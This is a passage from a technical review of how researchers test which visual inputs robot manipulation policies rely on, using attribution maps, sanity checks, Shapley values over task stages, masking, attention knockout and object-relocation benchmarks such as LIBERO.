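An invented example shows how much an attribution map depends on the choice of output. The gripper is over the rim of a bowl. The policy commands it to move 1 cm right and 2 cm down, and to close to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher blurs four image regions in turn.

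| Region blurred | Arm command in cm (right, forward, up) | Gripper command | Squared change, arm | Squared change, gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, −2) | 0.8 | – | – |
| bowl | (−1, 1, −1) | 0.7 | 6 | 0.01 |
| fingertips | (1, 0, −1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| plate | (1, 0, −2) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| table edge | (1, 1, −2) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

In the map for arm motion, the bowl has 75% of the total influence, and the fingertips and the table edge have 12.5% each. In the map for gripper closing, the fingertips have 98% and the bowl 2%. Both maps are correct. The policy uses the bowl to guide the arm and closes the gripper based on how the area around the fingertips looks. The example doesn't show whether closing depends on the fingers themselves or on the bit of rim between them.

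Adding the two columns gives one map for the whole action, in which the bowl accounts for 71% and the fingertips 18%. Measuring the arm's movement in metres instead of centimetres divides its squared changes by 10,000, which raises the fingertips' share to 98% even though the policy is the same. Researchers usually avoid this dependence on units by scaling each output by its spread in the training data, but a single map of the whole action always depends on the choice of scaling.

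### Early maps of robot networks

One way to avoid the problem of many outputs is to study a network that predicts classes. In *Interpretability in Contact-Rich Manipulation via Kinodynamic Images*, Mitsioni, Mänttäri and colleagues (2021) applied standard Grad-CAM in robot box-pushing and food-cutting tasks. Each input "image" was a grid with nine rows for displacements, forces and control inputs, and one column per time step. The network predicted whether the motion would continue, and the Grad-CAM map showed which sensor reading, at which moment, led to the prediction. They used these maps to distinguish networks that looked equivalent by their scores. The work is a precedent for using Grad-CAM in manipulation, but the network did not take camera images as input and was not a policy.

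Kim and Choi studied policies that use a camera and the feature-point design of Levine and colleagues. Simulated arms reached for a target, inserted a peg and opened a door, and a physical Baxter robot moved a block to its other hand. In the reaching task, most of the relevance fell on the target, with two stray points elsewhere. In the peg task, a point on the desk had a high relevance score. In the door task, points irrelevant to the task scored higher than the relevant ones. The policies still completed every task, and Kim and Choi conclude that a policy can succeed without using relevant image features.

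This conclusion is uncertain because relevance propagation also assigns relevance to features that never change. Suppose a torque equals 3*b* + 2*t*, where *b* depends on the target and *t* depends on a corner of the desk that is always in the same place. When *b* and *t* both equal 1, the desk gets 40% of the relevance, even though it only adds a constant and the target accounts for all the variation in torque between rollouts. Some of the stray points may be on fixed features like this, and they would cause no failures until someone moved the desk. The trend with difficulty is also based on three simulated tasks that differ in many ways besides difficulty.

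The changes over time are more informative. In all four tasks, the image's share of the relevance was high at the first step, then fell steeply as the share of the joint positions rose. At the start, the joint readings don't show where the target is, so the policy must get its location from the image. Kim and Choi suggest that the joint positions are enough later because they show which of a few learned trajectories the arm is on. When they switched the target mid-rollout, the relevance of the joint positions dropped suddenly, while that of the image and the joint velocities rose. The relevance of the joint positions recovered after several steps.

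### Does the map depend on the network?

Kim and Choi used three attribution methods and treated their agreement as supporting evidence. One was guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces unusually sharp maps by discarding negative values at every layer during the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues had already found that this sharpness depends little on what the network has learned.

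In its main test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. A classifier with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained one does it should change substantially. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Guided backpropagation, and its combination with Grad-CAM, gave almost the same picture however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird survived although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original, so a viewer who looked only at the outline would notice little change.

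In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise meaningless answers. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still highlighted plausible parts of the object. An edge detector, which involves no training, produces output very similar to some of these maps. People tend to accept a map because it outlines the object, but a method can produce that outline from the image alone.

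Relevance propagation also does poorly on the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that with one version, the bird's shape remains visible after several blocks of layers have been randomized, while a modified version removes much of the shape. All three of Kim and Choi's methods thus belong to families with known problems, and their agreement could partly reflect the input image rather than the policy. The response to the switched target is harder to dismiss, since an edge detector would not be expected to shift weight from joint readings to the image at that moment.

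Failing the test is not quite conclusive evidence against a method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the comparison must exclude confounding factors, and reports that guided and plain backpropagation do equally well in modified checks on purpose-built tasks.

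For a robot policy, it also matters which weights are randomised. Zhang and colleagues' attention map comes from the visual encoder, so randomising π0.5's entire action expert would not change it. Such a map can't explain the action, even if it describes the encoder accurately.

Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, ran the weight test on a robot policy. They wanted to know why Octo, an open policy trained on real robot data, failed in a simple simulator where a robot arm had to touch an object named by colour or shape. Neither the base nor the small version of Octo solved any task. They then froze Octo's transformer and trained new action networks on its output in about 50 configurations, but none succeeded. When they replaced that output with the true offset to the object, the best action networks reached 100% success after 80,000 training steps. This suggests that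 the training procedure worked and that the problem was the information coming out of Octo.

Kube and colleagues modified Grad-CAM so that *S* was the sum of the numbers that Octo's transformer passes to the action network. When they randomised the transformer's weights, most maps went blank and the rest turned to noise, so the method passed this check. On real images of a tidy table, Octo-base's map moved to the eggplant when the instruction named it. In simulation, its convolutional layers highlighted mostly irrelevant places. Octo-small highlighted the objects and the gripper well in simulation, but its map stayed the same whatever the instruction. They conclude that the base version overfitted to the look of its training images, while the small version lost the connection between words and objects.

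This diagnosis is useful because two versions that fail identically would need different repairs, but the maps support it only loosely. They score each patch by its effect on the sum of the transformer's outputs, which is not an action. If the action network depended on the difference between two outputs, a patch that raised one and lowered the other by the same amount would affect the arm's movement but score zero. The researchers also judged the maps by eye and scaled each one from 0 to 1, so a faint response can look as vivid as a strong one. They treated unexpected maps as outliers or possible signs of flaws in the policy, so few results could count against the method.

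### Testing the story told about a map

Even a map that reflects the network faithfully can mislead, because people add their own explanation of what the network is doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on attribution maps in 11 papers on networks that play video games. Forty were inferences about what the network had learned, and only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

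Atrey and colleagues tested the well-known claim that a network playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, has learned to aim at gaps in the wall of bricks. A map of one frame seems to support the claim because it shows high scores around a gap. But when they changed the state of the game to move the gap, the high scores did not follow it, even when they also mirrored the ball and the paddle.

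They recommend stating claims that an experiment can refute, in the form "certain objects score highly, so the network has learned a certain representation, which causes a certain behaviour." For a manipulation policy, the claim might be that the bowl scores highly because the policy represents the bowl's position, which makes the arm go wherever the bowl is. The experimenter then moves the bowl and checks whether the high scores and the arm both follow it. Kim and Choi's switched target is a partial test of this sort.

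The distinction between changing pixels and changing the scene matters just as much for robots. Blurring a patch has the same drawback as painting out the bowl, since the network's training data may not include such images. Moving the bowl avoids this problem but also changes the correct action. Ten centimetres to the left, the bowl may be close to the limit of the arm's reach and require a different approach, so the map need not shift as neatly as one would expect in a symmetrical game. If the map fails to follow the bowl, either the interpretation of the map was wrong or the policy learned the task only for some positions, but neither makes the original map inaccurate.

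### The share of influence on irrelevant regions

A map can contribute to a testable prediction without any story if researchers reduce it to a number. Zhang and colleagues did this with π0.5, using patch perturbation. Their Interventional Significance Score blurs a random set of patches, records how far the action moves, and repeats this with *N* different sets. If *mᵢ* is 1 when patch *i* stays sharp and 0 when it is blurred, *p* is the chance that it stays sharp, and *a*\* is the original action, the score is

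ISSᵢ = 1 / (*N*(1 − *p*)) · Σₖ (1 − *mᵢ*⁽ᵏ⁾) ‖*a*⁽ᵏ⁾ − *a*\*‖²

The score for patch *i* estimates the average disturbance to the action when that patch is blurred. Other patches are blurred at the same time, so even a patch with no effect gets a positive score, and only the differences between patches are meaningful. Blurring many patches at once also lets the method detect some information that appears in two places. With three cameras and 256 patches per image, blurring each patch separately would take 768 policy calls per frame. The researchers used 100, but a map still took 5.18 seconds, 66 times as long as one ordinary call, so the method suits analysis after the fact.

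The researchers then used the simulator's outlines to label every patch as robot, task-relevant object or support, or nuisance, such as wall, reflection or distractor. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the fraction of the most influential patches that are nuisance. If 6 of the 25 most influential patches are on the wall, the ratio is 0.24. Despite its name, the ratio gives each of these patches equal weight, regardless of how influential it is.

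They trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of trials on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Across tasks and seeds, the ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so a linear fit accounts for about 59% of the variation in success rate.

The correlation is strong for a measure that needs no rollouts, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation than its size suggests. It includes the familiar tasks, so part of it may reflect only the gap between familiar and new tasks. Object size may also explain part of it, because tasks with small objects may be harder and also leave more background for the influential patches to fall on. The researchers tried five cut-offs and highlight the one with the strongest correlation. Most importantly, they compared tasks within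 a single policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy with the lower ratio will do better when two policies attempt the same task, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their maps with maps of attention and vector length. They altered the irrelevant parts of 1,000 episodes in three ways and checked whether the map changed most when the action did. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for vector length. This ordering makes sense, but their score has an advantage in this test because it is calculated from changes in the action.

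The paper defines *p* in one place as the chance of keeping a patch and in another as the share of patches masked, so its setting of 0.3 could mean that 70% of the image was blurred or 30%. The method also assumes that the policy has one preferred action. If the arm could go around an obstacle on either side, a slight blur might change which side it chooses and give an unimportant patch a very high score.

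### When in the task the image matters

The stages of a task call for a different measure, one that gives a single number for each moment. Park, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention*, use such a number to decide how long a robot should follow an action chunk before taking a new observation. Their "Spatial Attention" has nothing to do with attention weights. For an observation *o* and a policy that assigns probabilities π(*a*|*o*) to actions, it is

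Att(*o*) = E[ ‖∇ₒ log π(*a*|*o*)‖² ]

which is large when a small change in the observation would make very different actions likely.

While the robot executes a chunk, its last observation becomes outdated. Park and colleagues model the accumulated error as random noise whose variance grows with elapsed time τ as τ²ᵞ. The planned actions then become less appropriate at a rate proportional to Att(*o*) τ²ᵞ. For a fixed number of policy calls, the total loss is smallest if the rate of calls is proportional to Att(*o*) raised to the power 1/(2γ + 1). If the variance grows in proportion to time, γ is ½, and quadrupling the sensitivity Att(*o*) doubles the optimal rate of calls.

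In a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, the sensitivity peaked when the robot grasped or inserted a part. Adapting the interval to the sensitivity, without changing the policy or its average interval, raised the success rate of a camera-based diffusion policy from 61% to 75%. In a physical test of lifting a cube from a moving slider, success in 50 rollouts rose from 42% to 92%. However, that policy received the cube's position from a separate pose estimator, so the physical result concerns sensitivity to position, not to the image.

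Even the camera-based version takes the gradient with respect to a compressed representation of the image, not individual pixels, because most single pixels are irrelevant to the task. A separately trained network produces this representation. Two other networks, trained on the demonstrations and not on the policy, supply the gradient. The measurement therefore describes how strongly the demonstrators' actions depended on the scene, and would be the same for a policy that ignored the image.

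If the actions scatter around an average μ(*o*) with variance σ² in every direction, Att(*o*) equals ‖∂μ/∂*o*‖²/σ², so a peak at the grasp can mean either that the action depends more steeply on the scene or that the demonstrators had less room to vary. Both are good reasons to take a new image, but only the steeper dependence would suggest that vision controls the action more strongly.

These peaks seem to contradict Kim and Choi's finding that the image's share of relevance falls as the arm nears the target, but that share can fall because the joint readings gain relevance, even if sensitivity to the image stays the same or rises. The tasks also differed, since Kim and Choi's policies had to choose among a few trained trajectories, which they could do from an early image, while inserting a part requires corrections until the end. This fits Lu and colleagues' result that their robot needed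 its vision-only policy most when it had to locate the base or fit parts together.

### Training policies to use the right regions

If dependence on irrelevant regions causes failures, preventing it during training should help. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, tested this with maps that a vision-language model made from the demonstrations. The model identified the objects that mattered at each point, and a soft spot around each one, blended over several frames, formed a target map *g* with values from 0 to 1. Training then minimised

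*L* = *L*₍imitation₎ + λ ‖(1 − *g*) ⊙ ψ²‖

where ψ is the policy's last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. Strong activations away from the chosen objects add to the loss.

On a physical arm, the researchers trained policies with and without this term on 100 demonstrations per setting, then ran ten rollouts of each. In the cluttered settings, they added irrelevant objects to the background.

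| Task | With target maps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Lift carrot, cluttered | 7/10 | 1/10 |
| Pull pot | 8/10 | 2/10 |
| Pull pot, cluttered | 6/10 | 0/10 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the overall difference of 28 successes against 8 could not. In a driving simulator, AutoFocus-IL raised the score on new routes from 12.2 to 30.2. The content of the maps evidently mattered there, since an earlier method with the same kind of penalty but maps based on human gaze scored 19.9, and AutoFocus-IL scored only 16.0 when its maps did not blend several frames.

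The experiment shows that penalising activity outside the chosen regions can improve a policy. It doesn't validate attribution maps, because it used no attribution method. Another model produced the experiment's maps to guide the policy's training, and they weren't derived from the trained policy. Low activity in a region also doesn't prove low influence, since later layers can amplify a weak signal. Each cell of the last convolutional layer draws on a much larger part of the image than the area it covers, so a cell on the carrot can contain information about the clutter beside it.

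In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one attention head of ACT to favour the object during picking and the container during placing, and to avoid distractors. They also gave the policy cropped images of the object and container, and pasted artificial distractors into the training images. In the harder of two simulated tasks, where the object and container both changed position, standard ACT's success rate fell from 99.7% in clean scenes to 14% in scenes with lookalikes, where the modified policy reached 88.5%. On a physical arm, the modified policy succeeded in 25 of 40 cluttered trials across two tasks, while standard ACT succeeded in none.

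Training with pasted distractors alone, without attention training or cropped pictures, reached 64% on the harder task. On the easier task, where the container stayed in place, it reached 100%, compared with 94.5% for the full method. A policy can therefore learn to ignore clutter without being taught where to attend, so better performance after attention training is weak evidence that attention was the cause. Chavan and colleagues treat attention maps as diagnostic, not as causal explanations. To get causal evidence, they swapped the cropped picture of the target for one of a distractor. The policy then chose the distractor between 35% and 91% of the time, up from at most 1%.

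Their measurements also suggest that insensitivity to clutter should not be the only goal. During placing, distractors changed the internal state of the policy trained only with pasted distractors even less than they changed that of the full version. But its state distinguished less clearly between a container on the left and one on the right, and the policy correctly placed only 66% of the objects it had picked up, compared with 100% for the full version. An attribution map of that policy could therefore show almost no influence from irrelevant regions even though a third of its placements fail.

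## Altering the camera input and running the task again

An attribution map describes a single action, but a LIBERO rollout can contain hundreds. To test whether a robot needs particular visual information, researchers remove or alter it, run the task to the end in closed loop and count the successes.

### Why the next action is weak evidence

Suppose that blurring the plate for one policy call shifts the arm by 2 cm, while blurring the rim of the bowl shifts it by 0.2 cm. The plate has ten times the influence on the next action, but the rim could have more influence on whether the task succeeds. The next image shows the arm out of place, and the policy may correct half of the 2 cm error at each call, which leaves less than 0.1 cm after five calls. If the 0.2 cm error instead grows by 30% per call, it reaches 2.8 cm after ten calls, and the fingers may miss the rim.

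Task success reflects both the corrections and the growth. However, researchers need many rollouts to compare two inputs, because each rollout yields only success or failure.

### Dividing a rollout into stages

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, used closed-loop tests to find which inputs OpenVLA-OFT depends on at each point in a task. The policy takes a third-person image, a wrist image, proprioception and an instruction. They chose ten tasks each from LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. For each task, they recorded one successful rollout and split it into stages at the points where the robot's actions changed sharply.

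They found these places with CUSUM, a standard method for detecting changes in a signal. For each possible boundary *c*, it compares the average command before and after:

*C*(*c*) = √( *n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) ) · |*m*₁ − *m*₂|

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of steps on the two sides of the boundary, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average commands on those sides, divided by the command's standard deviation over the rollout. The square root lowers the score of a boundary with few steps on one side, because an average over few steps is less reliable.

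In a 40-step rollout where the gripper command is −1 (open) for the first 24 steps and +1 (closed) for the other 16, the standard deviation is 0.98. *C* is highest with the boundary at step 24, where the gripper closes. The scaled averages then differ by 2.04 and the square root is 3.10, so *C* is 6.3. With the boundary at step 16, the second part includes eight open steps, so the difference falls to 1.36 and *C* falls to 4.2.

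Kim and Park did this for each dimension of the action and kept the strongest boundary if its score exceeded 5. They merged boundaries that were close together and moved each one to the nearest policy call, because OpenVLA-OFT produces eight actions per call and its input cannot change partway through. The tasks had three to six stages, most often five. These stages follow changes in the motion, so they may not match steps such as approach, grasp or transport.

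### Crediting each input at each stage

Kim and Park call one input during one stage a block. The wrist image during the second stage is a block, for example, and a task with five stages and four inputs has 20 blocks. To remove a block, they replaced a camera image with the average image for the suite, the joint readings with their average, or the instruction with an empty string for the length of the stage. The other inputs came live from the simulator, so if the arm went off course, the later images showed it.

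Removing one block at a time, like blurring one patch at a time, misses information that is available in two places. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing each block in many combinations. The researcher starts with every block removed, restores the blocks one by one in a random order, and runs the task after each step. Each block gets credit for the change in success when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

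φ(*b*) = average over orders of [ *V*(*P* ∪ {*b*}) − *V*(*P*) ]

*V*(*S*) is the success rate when only the blocks in *S* are intact, and *P* is the set of blocks restored before *b*.

Suppose a toy task has two stages, approach and grasp, and the policy has two inputs, a third-person camera and a wrist camera. The task succeeds exactly when the third-person camera works during the approach and at least one camera works during the grasp. The wrist camera makes no difference during the approach, so its value for that stage is 0. The other three camera-stage blocks can be restored in six orders.

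| First restored | Second | Third | Block that makes the task succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| third-person, approach | third-person, grasp | wrist, grasp | third-person, grasp |
| third-person, approach | wrist, grasp | third-person, grasp | wrist, grasp |
| third-person, grasp | third-person, approach | wrist, grasp | third-person, approach |
| wrist, grasp | third-person, approach | third-person, grasp | third-person, approach |
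| third-person, grasp | wrist, grasp | third-person, approach | third-person, approach |
| wrist, grasp | third-person, grasp | third-person, approach | third-person, approach |

The third-person camera during the approach gets 4/6 of the credit, and each camera during the grasp gets 1/6. The values add up to 1, which is the difference in success between having every input and having none. Removing one block at a time would have given both cameras a score of zero during the grasp, even though the robot needs at least one of them.

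Twenty blocks have over a million combinations, so Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders per task, which took 2,688 evaluations. They checked the sampling on artificial games small enough to solve exactly, and the average error with 128 orders was below 0.03.

### Which input mattered when

The most important input changed between adjacent stages in 25 of the 30 tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the wrist camera contributed most early, and proprioception became more important later. In LIBERO-Object, the wrist camera was again important early, and the third-person camera became more important towards the end. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction mattered most at first, followed by the wrist camera and proprioception.

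The LIBERO-Goal result is easy to understand because only the instruction distinguishes the suite's tasks. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy with no instruction succeeded in 9.8% of LIBERO-Goal rollouts, compared with 86.0% to 99.6% in the other three suites. The pattern in LIBERO-Spatial resembles Kim and Choi's finding that the relevance of joint positions rises during a movement, but here the evidence comes from task success.

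The wrist camera's early importance is harder to explain, since the gripper is usually still some way from the object. Part of the effect may come from the replacement image. An average of thousands of frames looks like nothing in the training data, so it could send the arm off course, and an early error has the most time to grow. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey images, blur and noise. The rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, but all of these images are unnatural, so the agreement doesn't rule out this explanation. The results also come from one policy and one starting state per task.

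Other tests confirm that policies depend heavily on the wrist camera. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs the cameras during a rollout, tested six policies with one camera removed. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2% to 43.3% with only the wrist camera and to 2.2% with only the third-person camera. The benchmark also blacked out both views or filled them with noise during single stages. Losing the image during the grasp did less harm than losing it during the reach, the transport or the moments before placement. This may be because the arm is already in position by the time the fingers close.

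This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that sensitivity to the scene peaks at the grasp. But their measure described the demonstrators' actions, and losing the image briefly does no harm if the remaining movement is simple.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A ranking of blocks is faithful if the blocks at the top are the ones the policy depends on. A deletion test removes the top-ranked blocks and measures how far the success rate falls. An insertion test removes everything except those blocks and measures how often the policy still succeeds. Kim and Park ran both tests with one to five blocks and summarised each as a single score, where higher is better.

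| How the blocks are ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from full rollouts | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| removing one block at a time in full rollouts | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| at random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The ranking based on the next action is much better than chance, so single-step measurements are somewhat useful, but it is clearly less faithful than the Shapley ranking on both tests. Removing one block at a time does almost as well as Shapley values on deletion but badly on insertion, as expected if it overlooks blocks that can substitute for each other. All the insertion scores are low because five of about 20 blocks are rarely enough to complete a task.

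The Shapley ranking has an advantage because Kim and Park computed it with the same replacement inputs and starting states that they used in the test. A fairer comparison would use new starting states.

Dividing the task into stages added little to finding which input matters most overall. When the researchers used the values to pick the single most important input for a task and removed it throughout, the success rate fell by 0.948. The drop was 0.931 with stages of equal length and 0.915 with no stages. Stages are still necessary for showing when an input matters.

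Kim and Park also measured whether two blocks from different stages work together, using

*I* = *V*(both) − *V*(first only) − *V*(second only) + *V*(neither)

with the other blocks held fixed. In the toy case, with the third-person camera intact during the approach, the two cameras during the grasp give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which means that each makes the other redundant. A positive value means that the blocks need each other. The strongest positive effect was between an earlier wrist image and later proprioception. Joint readings may be more useful once the wrist camera has brought the arm to the right place.

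When the researchers removed the earlier block of a redundant pair, the gripper's average distance from its original path grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm. In 62.5% of redundant pairs, the later block helped the task succeed without bringing the arm back to that path. In half of the control pairs, whose blocks had almost no joint effect, the later block did bring the arm back towards it. A change in the path is therefore a poor predictor of whether the task will succeed, and a change in a single action is even less reliable.

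### Hiding parts of the image

Blocking a camera hides its whole image, so it cannot show which part the policy needs. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured where several policies direct their attention and then covered parts of the image.

They first averaged the attention from the action tokens to the image patches in LIBERO-10 rollouts and compared it with the simulator's outlines of the robot and the relevant objects. Most of these tasks have two goals, so they split each rollout into halves. π0.5 placed 61% of its attention on the robot and the relevant objects in the first half and 58% in the second, while OpenVLA placed 54% and 56%.

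These totals barely change, but the object receiving attention does. When the instruction was to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot. The halves only roughly approximate stages, since each can contain an approach, a grasp and a release.

In the second step, the researchers covered one region throughout the rollout. They painted the first four regions in the table the colour of the background, and painted the background black. The table gives the average drop in success rate across four LIBERO suites, in percentage points.

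| Region covered | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| target object | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| gripper | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| whole robot | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| robot without gripper | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| background | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |

The regions that drew attention were mostly ones the policy needed, but the correspondence was only approximate. π0.5 needed to see the target and the gripper but hardly needed the rest of the arm, although the attention measure counts all three together. About 40% of its attention fell outside the robot and the objects, and covering the background considerably hurt performance. The policies may use the background to locate things, or they may fail because a black background is so unusual.

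The colour of the mask also made a large difference. Covering π0.5's gripper with a black mask lowered success by only 6.7 points, compared with 52.9 for a mask in the background colour. A black mask hides the gripper's appearance but still shows its position, which seems to be most of what π0.5 uses.

*LIBERO-VPro* reports nearly the opposite result for OpenVLA-OFT. Covering the target object lowered its success rate only from 97.0% to 91.3%, while covering the gripper or the points of contact lowered it to 16.2%. The results for the target probably differ because the benchmark's average includes masks that cover a quarter of the object or hide it for only part of the rollout. The difference for the gripper is harder to explain. It isn't safe to say which region OpenVLA-OFT depends on more until someone runs both kinds of mask on the same policy.

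### Blocking attention to the image

Shi and colleagues also left the picture intact and prevented the network from reading it. Adding −∞ to an attention score before the softmax sets its weight to zero:

softmax( *QK*ᵀ/√*d* + *M* ) *V*,  with *M* = −∞ for each blocked connection

Here *Q* holds the queries of the tokens doing the reading, and *K* and *V* hold the keys and values of the tokens they read. This test, called attention knockout, can separate two steps in π0.5. First, the image and text tokens exchange information. Then the action tokens read from both. The researchers blocked connections in every layer and ran 200 rollouts per suite, with these success rates:

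| Connections blocked in π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| actions reading images | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| actions reading text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| images and text reading each other | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| the last two together | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

On LIBERO-10, blocking image access during action generation took π0.5 from 93.5% to 0%. This confirms that the policy acts on what it sees, but a robot that cannot see would fail under almost any theory of its features. (The success rate on unaltered LIBERO-10 was only 75.0% in the masking tests, so the falls in the two experiments are not directly comparable.)

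In the last row, both routes are blocked, so the instruction cannot reach the action tokens. π0.5 still completed 71.5% of LIBERO-10 rollouts, but only 10.5% on LIBERO-Goal, close to the 9.8% of the image-only policy in *LangForce*. π0.5 can often infer the task from the image when each scene has only one task. It did much better on LIBERO-10 with both routes blocked than with only the exchange between images and text blocked. Text that has not exchanged information with the image may make the model's actions worse.

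Even the effect of hiding text needs careful interpretation. Hiding only the words of the instruction from the action tokens left LIBERO-10 success at 86.0%, while hiding only the start marker and the line break lowered it to 57.5%. Like image tokens, these markers can hold information from other tokens, so hiding them may remove that information too.

The same problem affects OpenVLA. Blocking its action tokens from attending to the image lowered success on LIBERO-Spatial from 75.5% to 44.0%, and blocking them from attending to the text lowered success to 0% on every suite. OpenVLA's text tokens come after the image tokens and can attend to them, so blocking the text also removes visual information that the text tokens have collected. The results therefore don't show that OpenVLA relies more on words than on vision.

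### Moving the object

Moving an object avoids unnatural images and tests for visual shortcuts, which are cues that work in the training scenes but are incidental to the task. The standard LIBERO test hardly checks for these shortcuts because its scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the policy picked up the soup. It also made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, failed completely when the target was moved more than 0.2 simulator units. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

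These failures depend on what changes in the picture. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested two layout changes separately and found that five policies lost little performance when extra objects appeared but much more when the target moved. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven policies under 22 disturbances. Extra objects did the least damage, leaving 78% of normal success on average, and partly blocked views did the most, leaving 33%. A policy that ignores extra objects has therefore not necessarily found the right one, since it may be going to the target's usual location.

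*LIBERO-VPro* moved the target and put another object in its old position. π0.5's success rate fell to 22.3% and OpenVLA-OFT's to 4.3%. Both policies' success rates stayed above 88% when extra objects shared only the target's colour or shape. On a physical arm, putting a substitute in the target's old position reduced π0.5's successes at a pick-and-place task from ten out of ten to one out of ten.

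Newer policies do better overall, but layout changes are still difficult for some of them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, where OpenVLA-OFT had scored 69.6% a year earlier. ΔWAM's success rate was 96.2% when the robot started in a different pose but 58.4% when the layout changed.

### Two shortcuts that lead to the same place

An arm that returns to an object's old position could be following the scene or the instruction. To find out which, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm went even if the grasp failed.

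OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the object that the scene's original task required, regardless of the new instruction. π0, π0.5 and a third model from the same family mostly went to where the requested object had been in training. The first group used the scene as a shortcut, and the second used the instruction as one. An experimenter who only moves the target can't distinguish the two shortcuts.

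π0.5 adds a complication, because its attention did follow the object. After the target moved, the attention from the object's name to the object's new position was 6.4 times the image average, yet the gripper first closed on the target in only 42 of 200 rollouts. An attention map would have suggested that the policy was tracking the target correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then used knockouts to test whether this information had any effect. Under a stricter count, which excluded positions where another task's target had stood, there were 29 successful reaches instead of 42. That number fell to 0 when they stopped the image tokens from reading the instruction, and rose to 64 when they stopped the action tokens from reading it. The network was using the object's new position, but the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens made the arm reach toward the old one.

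In unaltered scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact, similar to the result in Shi and colleagues' tests. Blocking a connection in a familiar scene can therefore make the connection seem to do nothing, even though it causes failures in other scenes.

The researchers turned this into a correction that requires no training. Each of π0.5's refinement steps follows a predicted velocity *v*. They replaced it with

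*ṽ* = *v*₍direct route blocked₎ + 5 ( *v* − *v*₍object names hidden from the main image₎ )

which removes the pull of the direct route and strengthens the contribution of the named object. On LIBERO-Object with moved targets, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The correction failed for a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the right object in the first place. Two objects can thus cause the same failure for different reasons, one because the policy does not locate it and the other because the policy locates it and goes elsewhere.

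Success also depended on how far the target had moved. When the old position was empty, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved farther. This is consistent with Grant and colleagues' physical test, where the unmodified policy followed an object moved 10 to 15 cm. They suggest that such failures occur because the policy replays remembered coordinates, an explanation examined in a later section.

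### Choosing the wrong object

A policy can also choose the wrong object when it has no bias towards an old position. Chavan and colleagues tested this with ACT on tasks where the target's position varied during training. They scored picking, lifting and placing separately, counting each step only when the previous one had succeeded.

With three objects of the target's colour on the table, ACT picked the right one in 39.2% of rollouts. When it did, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the same shape as the correct one, picking stayed at 97.5% but correct placing fell to 33.9%. ACT apparently chose objects mainly by colour and containers mainly by shape, although this may be true only of the few items tested.

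The movements were almost unaffected. ACT could still grasp, lift and place, but it often grasped the wrong object or placed an object at the wrong container. A feature that switches on at every grasp could therefore behave normally throughout a failed rollout, so a researcher trying to explain the failure would need to check whether the feature's activations also identify the object being grasped.

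## Probes: what can be read out of the activations

A probe can check whether a policy's activations contain information that a researcher can label, such as the identity of the object being grasped. The probe learns to predict the label from recorded activations while the policy stays frozen.

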